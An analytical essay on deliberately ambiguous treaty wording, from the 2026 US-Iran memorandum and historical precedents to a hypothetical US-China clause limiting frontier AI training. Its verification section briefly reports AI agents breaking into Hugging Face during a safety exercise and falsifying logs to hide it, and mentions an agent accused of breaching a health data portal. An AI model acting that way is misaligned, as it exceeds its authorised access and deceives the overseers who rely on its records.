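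The verb "terminate" was consistent with the US view that the resolutions were in force, and the promise required no immediate concession. Termination would follow "an agreed upon schedule as part of the final deal", so Washington kept the resolutions as leverage until Iran accepted nuclear limits. The parties agreed in paragraph 14 that a binding Council resolution would endorse the final deal. The United States would see that resolution as repealing the old ones, while Iran would see it as a formality.

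The paragraph is also unclear about whether the demand that Iran suspend enrichment would end. The drafters listed the resolutions as a type of sanction, but the demand is an order about Iran's own conduct. If the entire resolutions ended, the order would end too, but an American negotiator could argue that the United States had promised to remove only the penalties. The same list includes resolutions of the IAEA's Board of Governors, which are not sanctions in the usual sense, so the drafters were probably using "sanction" loosely and meant the resolutions as a whole.

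### What each side said about the text

An unnamed American official quoted by Acton dismissed criticism of the wording, saying, "People shouldn't read too much into the language." The official thought that "the understandings we have with each other" mattered more than the document. American and Iranian negotiators also had private understandings in 2013, but they produced a text that both governments could quote. The 2026 text gave outsiders little help in checking what the understandings were.

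Mojtaba Khamenei, who had succeeded his father, Ali Khamenei, as Supreme Leader, announced on 18 June that he had permitted the signing despite having a "different view". He added that future meetings would not mean "acceptance of the enemy's position". According to Turani, he said he had received assurances that Iran's rights would be protected. Ali Khamenei had reacted similarly to the Joint Plan. Hossein Shariatmadari, the Kayhan editor who had attacked the Joint Plan, was again among the loudest opponents, and crowds in Tehran and Mashhad chanted death threats against Araghchi and the chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf.

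According to *The Peace That Was Not One*, an early commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Washington presented the memorandum as a set of benefits that Iran would receive only if it complied, while Tehran presented it as recognition of Iranian sovereignty and an end to American military pressure. The commentary says that ambiguity may have helped to secure the signatures, but warns that carrying out such a text becomes "negotiation by another name".

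The two governments gave conflicting accounts of whether they were discussing the nuclear programme. After a first round of talks in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, Vice President JD Vance said they had made "a lot of good progress" on nuclear matters. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the Americans had presented their positions and there had been "no discussion of details". Later events suggest that Baghaei's account was more accurate.

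### How the memorandum broke down

Fighting resumed about two weeks after the memorandum was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. The negotiators had just set up working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and dispute resolution, and they still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. On 14 July American forces reimposed the naval blockade of Iran's ports, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). On 28 July the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026) carried an article by Ariel Levite that described the memorandum as dead in all but name.

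Ambiguous wording did contribute to this, but it concerned shipping rather than enrichment. Boxerman reports in the New York Times article *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that Iranian officials cited ambiguous language to declare that some ships were passing without their permission, and that Iran then fired on some of them. The language was most likely paragraph 5, under which Iran "will make arrangements using its best efforts" for safe passage. Iran could read this as authority to manage the traffic, while the United States could read it as a duty to let ships through. According to The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*, Iran accused the Americans of breaking the agreement by opening another shipping lane that Iran did not manage.

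Paragraph 5 also contains the only rights language in the memorandum. Iran and Oman were to define the strait's future administration in line with "applicable international law" and "the sovereign rights of coastal states". This wording put an American principle next to an Iranian one, much as the 2013 wording on enrichment had. But the parties in 2013 had also agreed on what would happen next at Natanz, while in 2026, although captains had to choose a route every day, the parties had not agreed on who could send a tanker through the strait.

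The enrichment wording contributed very little directly to the collapse, because the parties never got far enough to test it. Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal could start only once both sides had begun to carry out the provisions on the ceasefire, the blockade, the strait, oil waivers and frozen funds, and could continue only while both sides kept doing so. When the strait and blockade provisions failed, Iran had grounds for refusing to discuss enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) found that both sides had violated the ceasefire and that their contacts through mediators had involved "little focus on nuclear issues".

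The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an extension. Baghaei said that day, "We have not entered into any negotiations." This is consistent with the two earlier meetings if he meant negotiations on the final deal. Trump said the Iranians would not make "the kind of deal I consider necessary". He may have been referring to enrichment, but MercoPress described the strait as the main sticking point.

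The memorandum's vagueness on enrichment may have indirectly weakened it. Davenport reports that Republicans and Democrats both criticised Iran's immediate sanctions relief and vague nuclear commitments, which gave Trump less reason to defend the memorandum when it ran into trouble. Iran also had no gains on enrichment to lose if the memorandum failed, whereas in 2014 it had an agreed description of its future programme to protect. Both effects look small compared with those of a naval blockade and attacks on shipping.

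### The proposals of autumn 2026

By autumn the two governments were arguing about when to discuss the nuclear programme. The United States wanted it in the negotiations from the outset, while Iran first wanted an end to the blockade and relief from oil sanctions, according to Geo News' *Qatar presents Iran with new draft deal to end ME war* (2026). In September Iran proposed a seven-step plan that left nuclear matters until after the strait had reopened, and Trump rejected it. On 2 November Baghaei said that Iran had condensed the plan so that the parties could carry it out in two days, but that nuclear talks could still begin only after Iran had verified that its conditions were met, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026).

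A few days later, after Trump's party had lost ground in the midterm elections, officials from the region described a Qatari bridging proposal that would also be carried out over two days. On the first day, the United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen funds, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. On the second, Iran would reopen the strait, and talks on the enriched uranium would follow. Business Standard's *Iran reviewing Qatar's proposals on nuclear deal with US amid war* reports that one official stressed that Iran was not yet willing to negotiate on its nuclear activities.

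On 9 November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported a Qatari and Pakistani proposal for enrichment in Iran at up to 3.67%, the ceiling in the 2015 deal. The outlets that relayed the report differ on what the United States had accepted. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes an initiative by the mediators "to limit" enrichment to 3.67% and a preliminary agreement that the parties are considering. According to 1news.az's *Media*, the United States "has agreed to allow" enrichment at that level, and Weiss also describes an American agreement to permit enrichment. A proposal from mediators is much weaker evidence of American policy than American consent, and both versions rest only on Al Arabiya's sources.

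The two verbs also repeat the old dispute, since "limit" suggests that Iran would otherwise be free to enrich more, while "allow" suggests that it needs permission. A final text could avoid both, as the Joint Plan did by using "involve". Its drafters would still have to settle much that the reports leave out, including whether a suspension would come first and what limits would apply to centrifuges and stocks, on which breakout time depends.

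Neither government publicly embraced any proposal from the mediators. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated that enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The next day Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic issues, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) recounts. On 13 November the IAEA raised concerns about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors had never visited. Iran had told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and Israel attacked on the day the inspectors were due to arrive.

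Araghchi told a state-owned newspaper that keeping the highly enriched uranium in Iran was a red line but that a "fair solution" was possible, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). Iranian officials had previously mentioned diluting the uranium under IAEA supervision, which the two presidents had accepted as a minimum in June. Trump said on 20 November that Iran did not want a deal "that's acceptable to me". The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that a Qatari foreign ministry official said on 1 December that mediators were still trying to revive the talks, with the two sides still sharply at odds over the strait.

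## When deliberately ambiguous agreements hold and when they fail

The United States and Iran were fighting over the shipping clause of the Islamabad memorandum within about two weeks of announcing it. They had lived with the Joint Plan's enrichment clause for more than two years, although they disagreed about it just as openly. Both clauses were ambiguous, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the difference. Governments have also signed ambiguous texts on Taiwan, the territories Israel occupied in 1967, Iraq's weapons and the water of the Jordan River. Some held, in that the parties kept to them while still disagreeing about what they meant.

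### What the United States "acknowledges" about Taiwan

President Richard Nixon ended his visit to China in February 1972 with the *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), usually called the Shanghai Communiqué. Much of it states the Chinese and American positions in separate paragraphs, including those on Vietnam, Korea and Japan. On Taiwan, China declares that the island is one of its provinces and that American forces must leave. The United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the strait believe there is a single China and Taiwan belongs to it, and adds that it "does not challenge that position".

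An American can read this as a report of what Chinese people believe, without a judgment on whether they are right. A Chinese reader can answer that a government which acknowledges a claim and declines to challenge it has accepted it in practice. Beijing has been fairly careful not to overstate the American position. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nixon's China's Visit and "Sino-U.S. Joint Communiqué"* repeats the American sentence word for word and does not claim that Washington recognised Chinese sovereignty.

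The 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between the United States and China contains hardly any precise limits. The United States promised to reduce its forces on Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes", with no numbers or dates. The agreement still held, probably because neither government had to act on Taiwan's status immediately and both wanted better relations as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. They established diplomatic relations in 1979 and have argued about Taiwan ever since without going to war over it.

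### Withdrawal "from territories"

In Resolution 242, adopted after the Six-Day War of 1967, the Security Council called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) compares this with the French version, which most naturally means "from the occupied territories". Readers of the English text can argue that Israel may keep some of the land, while readers of the French can argue that it must leave all of it. Byers cites the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who wrote that some delegates would accept the text in only one of the two languages, and that the ambiguity was there because Israel pressed for it.

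Israel held the land and could follow its reading of Resolution 242 by staying where it was, while Egypt could follow its reading only by getting the land back. Pehar (2005), in *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, notes that the resolution also didn't specify which party should take which steps. He cites a former Egyptian foreign minister's memoir, in which President Nasser compared negotiating on the resolution to a "dark room" with no exit for Egypt. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Israel later returned the Sinai under a separate treaty of 1979. Diplomats still cite Resolution 242, but its wording had little influence on what either side did.

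### "Serious consequences" for Iraq

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported that Iraq had failed to comply, the Council would "convene immediately" to consider the situation. The members did not specify whether a state could then attack Iraq without another vote.

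The British attorney general argued that Iraq's breach revived the authorisation to use force that the Security Council had given in 1990 and suspended at the 1991 ceasefire. He added that the Council had promised in Resolution 1441 only to consider the matter, and would have required a further decision if it had wanted one. Opponents replied that the ceasefire resolution had ended the old authorisation, and that Resolution 1441 attached no legal consequence to a breach and lacked the usual phrase "use all necessary means".

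Byers finds both arguments plausible and thinks the members almost certainly knew this. He cites press reports that the French ambassador in Washington advised the White House in February 2003 to rely on its own reading and stop seeking a second resolution. The ambassador reportedly warned that if the White House tried and failed to get one, nobody would doubt that the war was illegal.

The rival readings mattered almost at once. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction*, written before Iraq declared its weapons, predicted that Washington would treat a false declaration as grounds for war and that other members would disagree. The Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* advised the vice president's lawyer on 7 December 2002 that false statements or omissions would by themselves be a "further material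 breach". The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, about four months after the vote.

### The open reservation in Antarctica

Seven of the twelve governments that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty claimed parts of the continent. Some of the claims overlapped, and other governments recognised none of them, as Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* recounts. Under Article IV of the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), nothing in the treaty renounces any party's claim or prejudices another party's refusal to recognise it. The negotiators protected both positions explicitly instead of looking for a phrase that everyone could read differently.

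Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty has a single meaning, unlike an ambiguous clause. Argentina and Britain claim some of the same land, but both can explain the article truthfully at home. Neither can accuse the other of misdescribing it, as the editor of Kayhan accused John Kerry of misdescribing the Joint Plan of Action in 2013.

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, no activity while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a territorial claim, and no party may make a new one. If Britain builds a research station on land that Argentina claims, it gains no legal advantage, so Argentina has no legal reason to object. Ambiguity alone gives no such protection, so every year of tolerated enrichment gave Iran another fact to cite in support of a right to enrich. This is partly why American officials kept repeating that they recognised no such right. The 2015 deal's non-precedent clause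 provided only some of the protection that Article IV does.

Governments could openly reserve their positions on sovereignty in Antarctica at little political risk, because the continent had no permanent population and no government's survival depended on its claim. The rest of the Antarctic Treaty is strict. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and lets observers visit any station at any time. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if all parties to the dispute agree, so no claimant can force a ruling on sovereignty. Openly reserving their positions on enrichment would have done Barack Obama and Hassan Rouhani far more political damage at home in 2013, though even adversaries can sometimes sign a text containing each other's claims, as the Shanghai Communiqué shows.

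### Whether ambiguity serves both sides

Byers defends deliberate ambiguity as a "legal safety valve" that buys time. In his account, France and Russia feared in 2002 that, without a resolution, the United States would justify an invasion by claiming a broad right of pre-emptive self-defence, which might weaken the general ban on force. Through Resolution 1441, they gave Washington a plausible argument based on Iraq's own history with the Council, which limited the damage to one case. The resolution may therefore have protected the ban even though it did not prevent the war. Byers infers most of this from the text and the members' interests, so it is more a reasonable interpretation than a documented plan. He reports that the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq very tightly, which suggests members did not want to repeat the experience.

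Pehar cites writers who take the opposite view, from the eighteenth-century diplomat François de Callières to Henry Kissinger. They see ambiguity as an advantage for the party that understands it better or can impose its own reading later. The psychologist Herbert Kelman criticised the 1993 Oslo declaration between Israel and the Palestinians on these grounds, arguing that the stronger party was better placed to settle the open points in its own favour.

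Pehar's main example is the failed 1999 talks on Kosovo at Rambouillet. Kosovo's Albanians wanted a referendum on independence, and the Serbian side refused. The mediators' draft called for a final settlement after three years "on the basis of the will of the people". The United States then privately assured the Albanians that this meant a referendum, and the draft gave the head of a foreign mission the final say on how to interpret its civilian provisions. A Serbian negotiator could therefore expect someone else to choose between the two readings, and had little reason to trust the ambiguous wording. The Serbian side rejected the draft, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March.

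Pehar goes further and argues that American diplomats used the clause to provoke this refusal. His evidence for this claim is thinner, relying on a remark attributed to an unnamed aide of the American secretary of state. He also concedes that the foreign mission itself may have troubled the Serbs more than the clause did.

*What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* accepts that ambiguity does not always have to serve the stronger side, but argues that people who face an ambiguity need to resolve it and can be sure of doing so only by building shared beliefs. Byers, by contrast, thinks that states can sometimes keep two readings indefinitely. The Shanghai Communiqué supports Byers, since Washington and Beijing have never come to share a belief about Taiwan.

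The closest parallel to the Iranian wording comes from the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights, but Israel preferred fixed quantities because it feared that a recognised right would grow with Jordan's needs. In *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein use interviews with negotiators to trace how the phrase "rightful allocation" ended the deadlock. The phrase gave Jordan a reference to rights while leaving the annex to define the allocation, as Israel wanted. Under the annex, as given in USIP's *Treaty of Peace Between the State of Israel and the Hashemite Kingdom* (1994), Israel pumps 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River each summer and Jordan gets the rest. The treaty combined the right and the allocation in one phrase, whereas the Joint Plan addressed the right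 to enrich and the enrichment programme in separate sentences.

The treaty ran into trouble in March 1999, after a very dry winter. The Sea of Galilee held 5.6 billion cubic feet of water, against an average of 14 billion, and Israel's water commissioner told Jordan that he planned to cut its supply by 40%, the news agency JTA reported. The negotiators had not provided for a severe shortage or settled who would pay for desalination. Jordan's parliament protested but rejected a motion to cancel the treaty, and the two governments put the matter on hold while they looked for a compromise. The dispute was over quantities and costs, and the word "rightful" does not seem to have caused any difficulty.

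*Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008), by the geographer Itay Fischhendler, found that the drafters of this treaty had left some points vague so that the parties could adjust supplies in a crisis without renegotiating. His *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008) found that clarifying such points becomes much harder when politics and rainfall are unstable, and that a disagreement can escalate very quickly once it passes a threshold. So the flexibility was hardest to use in the conditions it was meant for. *Water Diplomacy Creating Value and Building Trust in Transboundary Water Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, is more favorable to the treaty and emphasizes the joint committee, with three members from each side, that it set up to deal with later problems.

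### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions, each with a question that an observer could try to answer before the outcome is known.

1. **The open point can wait.** Could each government leave it undecided for years without losing what it most wants?
2. **Precise limits fix conduct.** Could an official who had never heard of the rival readings tell what the text allows tomorrow?
3. **Each side can see a breach.** Would it find out in time to respond?
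4. **Neither side must act on its own reading soon.** Will any deadline, crisis or appointed official force a choice between the readings?
5. **Successors keep the bargain.** Would a new government that disliked the text still lose something by leaving it?

| Condition | Shanghai Communiqué | Resolution 242 | Resolution 1441 | Israel–Jordan water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Yes | For Israel, but not for Egypt | No | Yes |
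| Precise limits | No | No | On inspections, but not on force | Yes, except in drought |
| Visible breach | Partly | Parties disagreed on what a breach was | Disputed | Yes |
| No need to act soon | Yes | No | No | Until the drought of 1999 |
| Successors | Kept it | Had little to keep | Not tested | Kept it in 1999 |

The first and fourth conditions best separate the successes from the failures. Precise limits matter less where nobody has to act, as over Taiwan, and much more where somebody opens a valve or runs a centrifuge every day. Four cases cannot prove this, especially when the conditions come from those same cases. The fifth condition is also nearly circular if observers judge it afterwards, since a text that every successor keeps has held by definition.

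The Iranian texts are a partly independent test.

| Condition | Joint Plan, 2013 | 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Met: Iran kept enriching, and most sanctions stayed | Met for at least the first ten years |
| Precise limits | Mostly met, with gaps on construction and dates | Met, apart from a few loose terms |
| Visible breach | Met at declared sites | Met at declared sites while Iran carried out the deal |
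| No need to act soon | Met: the final deal was still to come | Met at first; expiring limits would have raised the question again from 2026 |
| Successors | Not tested: Obama and Rouhani stayed in office | Failed in May 2018 |

The 2015 deal met four conditions when Donald Trump abandoned it, and clearer wording about the right to enrich would probably not have changed his decision. He objected to the deal's expiry dates, which would have been the same with a clause reserving both sides' positions, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty. The Shanghai Communiqué, which covered Taiwan, was not a ratified treaty either, yet Nixon's successors kept to it, so legal form does not explain the different outcomes. Repudiating the communiqué would have put a valuable relationship with China at risk. Trump gave up very little trade or cooperation with Iran, and he considered the limits he was giving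 up on its nuclear programme inadequate.

The other conditions then failed one after another, as Iran exceeded the limits and inspectors gradually lost the ability to monitor the programme. The fourth had failed by August 2025, because Resolution 2231 was about to expire and the E3 would lose the snapback option if they did not use it before then.

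## Whether such wording could settle disputes over AI development

No treaty preserves a right to develop artificial intelligence the way Article IV of the NPT preserves a right to nuclear energy, and the Security Council has never ordered a country to stop developing AI. The main dispute is between the United States and China, and it is mostly about computer chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. China objects that such restrictions obstruct AI development, which it says all countries have an equal right to pursue.

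### What China means by equal rights

China made this claim in general terms in its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) of October 2023. The initiative states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which plainly covers American chip controls. A later passage, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the phrase "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". The United Nations circulated the initiative as a General Assembly document, but this did not give it legal force. A Chinese action plan of July 2025 put more emphasis on helping developing countries obtain and use AI.

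The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the drafting of Resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China led the drafting of Resolution 78/311, on helping countries build their own capacity. The Chinese text calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which an opponent of export controls can cite. But neither resolution is binding or declares a right to develop AI, and both cover only non-military uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that join it, but it protects people's rights against misuse of AI and gives states no right to develop it.

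The distinction between being free to enrich and having a claim on other states' help also applies to AI. Nobody seriously disputes that China is free to train AI models, since no rule of international law forbids it. China complains that the United States makes this harder by refusing to sell it the best chips, so its call for "equal rights" is mainly a claim about what other countries owe it. The closest provision in the NPT, the undertaking to facilitate exchanges of equipment, did not override American export controls.

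Article IV also reassured states that had promised never to make nuclear weapons. No country has yet given up anything comparable in AI, so a right to peaceful development would have little to protect. The question would become serious if governments began negotiating limits on AI development.

Some in China already expect such limits to favour the United States. A Chinese commentator named Chen told Asia Times that Washington wants global AI rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations, and that it will not compromise on access to technology or export controls. His suspicion has some basis, because a freeze on development would preserve whatever lead existed when it began.

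### One dialogue with two names

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in May 2024, then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first exchange took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed.

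*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes both the American and Chinese accounts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel "for SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents". The rest is nearly identical, although the next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

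"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses only "AI". When reporters asked about the name, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The reply resembles the American sentence on Taiwan in the Shanghai Communiqué, which acknowledges the other side's position without adopting it.

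This is a looser arrangement than constructive ambiguity, because the two governments did not have to sign the same text. That made it easy to reach, but left them without a common text to consult if they disagree. The two names could themselves cause a disagreement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not an "SI incident". That argument would be weak, because the White House uses the term for all AI.

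The lack of a threshold for using the channel is a bigger problem than its name. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests notifying the other side when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

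The two thresholds would produce different results. VOA mentions that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same in China, Triolo's rule would require a call to Beijing, while Chan's would require one only if the breach caused serious damage. An official could not follow both rules, so the governments would have to choose one.

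### What followed in November

Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called in October for China and the United States to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" for AI (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). His ministry had already said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States had narrower aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said before the presidents' next meeting that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

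Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

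Bessent described the understanding in at least two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but ended the same sentence by ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires by itself at an incoming missile might break the first rule and comply with the second. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI always to remain under human control and did not limit this to the military. The two governments have therefore endorsed human control in general, without agreeing in writing on what it applies to.

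Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rules took effect on the day the presidents met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the curbs among the main tests of the détente. The dialogue had so far continued alongside the chip controls, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

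### A hypothetical clause

Suppose the two governments decided to limit the training of their most advanced models, and their negotiators used the Joint Plan's sentence on enrichment as a template. The following clause is hypothetical.

> A comprehensive arrangement would involve a mutually defined frontier training programme in each country, with practical limits and transparency measures to ensure that it remains under human control.

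"Frontier" here means the largest and most capable models of the day. The clause doesn't mention chips or a right to develop AI, so each government could explain it at home in its own terms.

| Words | A Chinese reading | An American reading |
|---|---|---|
| "In each country" | The United States accepts China as an equal | Both countries have programmes, which may differ greatly in size |
| "Mutually defined" | Washington may no longer restrict China's programme by itself | China's programme depends on American agreement |
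| "Practical limits" | Agreed limits replace chip controls | Chip controls are one of the practical limits |
| "Under human control" | A principle for all AI | A rule about military decisions and loss of control |

In 2013, the words "mutually defined" reassured the United States, because only Iran's programme was to have limits and the six powers would help to set them. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, the same words would give Beijing a say over American companies. Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, although he also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The White House could perhaps argue that a bilateral limit is not globalist, but it would still have to defend a Chinese veto over American AI training.

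Chip licences would cause trouble even sooner. If the clause had been in force on 16 November 2026, China could have argued that the new rules shrank its programme without its consent, and the United States could have answered that the clause does not mention exports. Commerce Department officials grant or refuse licences all the time, so they would have to act on one of these readings almost immediately. Deliberately ambiguous texts have usually failed in that situation. In 2013, by contrast, Iran's centrifuges could keep running whichever government was right about the NPT.

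Other parts of the comparison are more favourable. The question of whether China has an equal right to AI in principle could stay open for decades. A later American president might also have more reason to keep an AI agreement than Trump had to keep the 2015 deal, because leaving it would free a strong competitor from the agreement's limits. Trump himself, who has two years left as president, has tied good relations to his and Xi's leadership, telling Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as both were in office.

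### How fast a limit would lose its meaning

The hypothetical clause would need a numerical limit, as the Joint Plan did. The obvious choice is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Chips, electricity and time constrain training compute, and engineers can estimate it before a training run starts.

A compute cap would loosen over time in a way that the cap on enrichment level did not. Uranium enriched to 3.67% is the same material in 2015 and 2030, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold gain each year. The table shows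 how many times as much compute would have been needed on the cap's first day to match what a fixed amount achieves later.

| Years after the cap | Halving every 14 months | Threefold gain each year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 9 | 28 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 27 | 147 |
| 5 | 20 | 243 | about 4,100 |

If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap that held for five years would end up allowing models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. The 2015 deal's main limits on enrichment capacity ran for ten years. The 243-fold estimate assumes that progress continues at its past rate, which is far from certain. A cap on large training runs might slow that progress by preventing large experiments.

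Negotiators could lower the cap each year to compensate. Cutting it to a third annually would offset a threefold annual gain. But if the gain followed the fast estimate, the permitted models would still be about 17 times further ahead after five years. If it followed the slow one, the cap would have tightened about twelvefold in real terms. The parties would have to agree in advance on a forecast of research progress or renegotiate the most contentious number in the agreement every year.

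Centrifuges also improve, so the 2015 deal specified which models Iran could use and how many. That worked because Iran had a handful of models and inspectors could test them. Improvements in AI training methods are largely ideas and software, which researchers can adopt without installing anything an inspector could see.

Delay in the negotiations would matter as well. Negotiators took about 20 months to turn the Joint Plan's "mutually defined" programme into the long-term limits of July 2015. *When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would double five times in 20 months, for example from one hour when negotiators agreed on the clause to 32 hours when they agreed on the limits.

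Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and the trend could slow. The comparison also makes the ambiguous wording of 2013 look better than it was if it leaves out the interim measures, since Iran kept enrichment to 5% for most of those 20 months. An AI agreement could also include an interim cap, but the parties would then need a number in the first text, and postponing the numbers was one of the main attractions of the Joint Plan's wording.

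### What inspectors could check

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker is fairly hopeful about verification. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and large data centres are hard to hide. Baker concluded that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This preparation includes developing ways to check what chips are doing without exposing the owner's secrets, at an acceptable price.

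That condition is hard to meet. At Natanz, inspectors could count the centrifuges and sample the gas to learn what the plant was producing. In a data centre they could count the chips, but to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, they would need records of the computation or special features in the hardware. Inspectors would also have to consider that the AI system under inspection might tamper with the evidence. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

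Location is also harder to define. The 2015 deal confined enrichment to Natanz, but a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia, which is why Washington wrote its November rules. A limit on training "in each country" would miss training done this way. Drafters could limit companies instead, but then a company could set up a subsidiary elsewhere, and countries outside the agreement would have to help with inspections.

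Iran's enrichment programme belonged to the state, so the government that signed the deal could order the centrifuges to stop. Private companies train the leading American AI models, and a president who signed a political agreement like the 2015 deal would still need domestic authority to limit those companies. Triolo thinks even the modest incident channel requires each government to first make its AI companies report serious incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has institutions that can test models and also have authority over national security and diplomacy. The IAEA and national regulators were already doing such work in nuclear matters decades before 2013.

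A finished model is also much easier to keep than enriched uranium. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a computer file. Iran could sell or dilute its excess uranium, and inspectors could weigh what remained. A developer that surrendered the file might keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it had deleted every one. If the developer had published the weights, anybody could have them. China's 2023 initiative, in which it claims equal rights, also favours making AI publicly available on open-source terms, which would conflict with a limit on who may hold powerful models.

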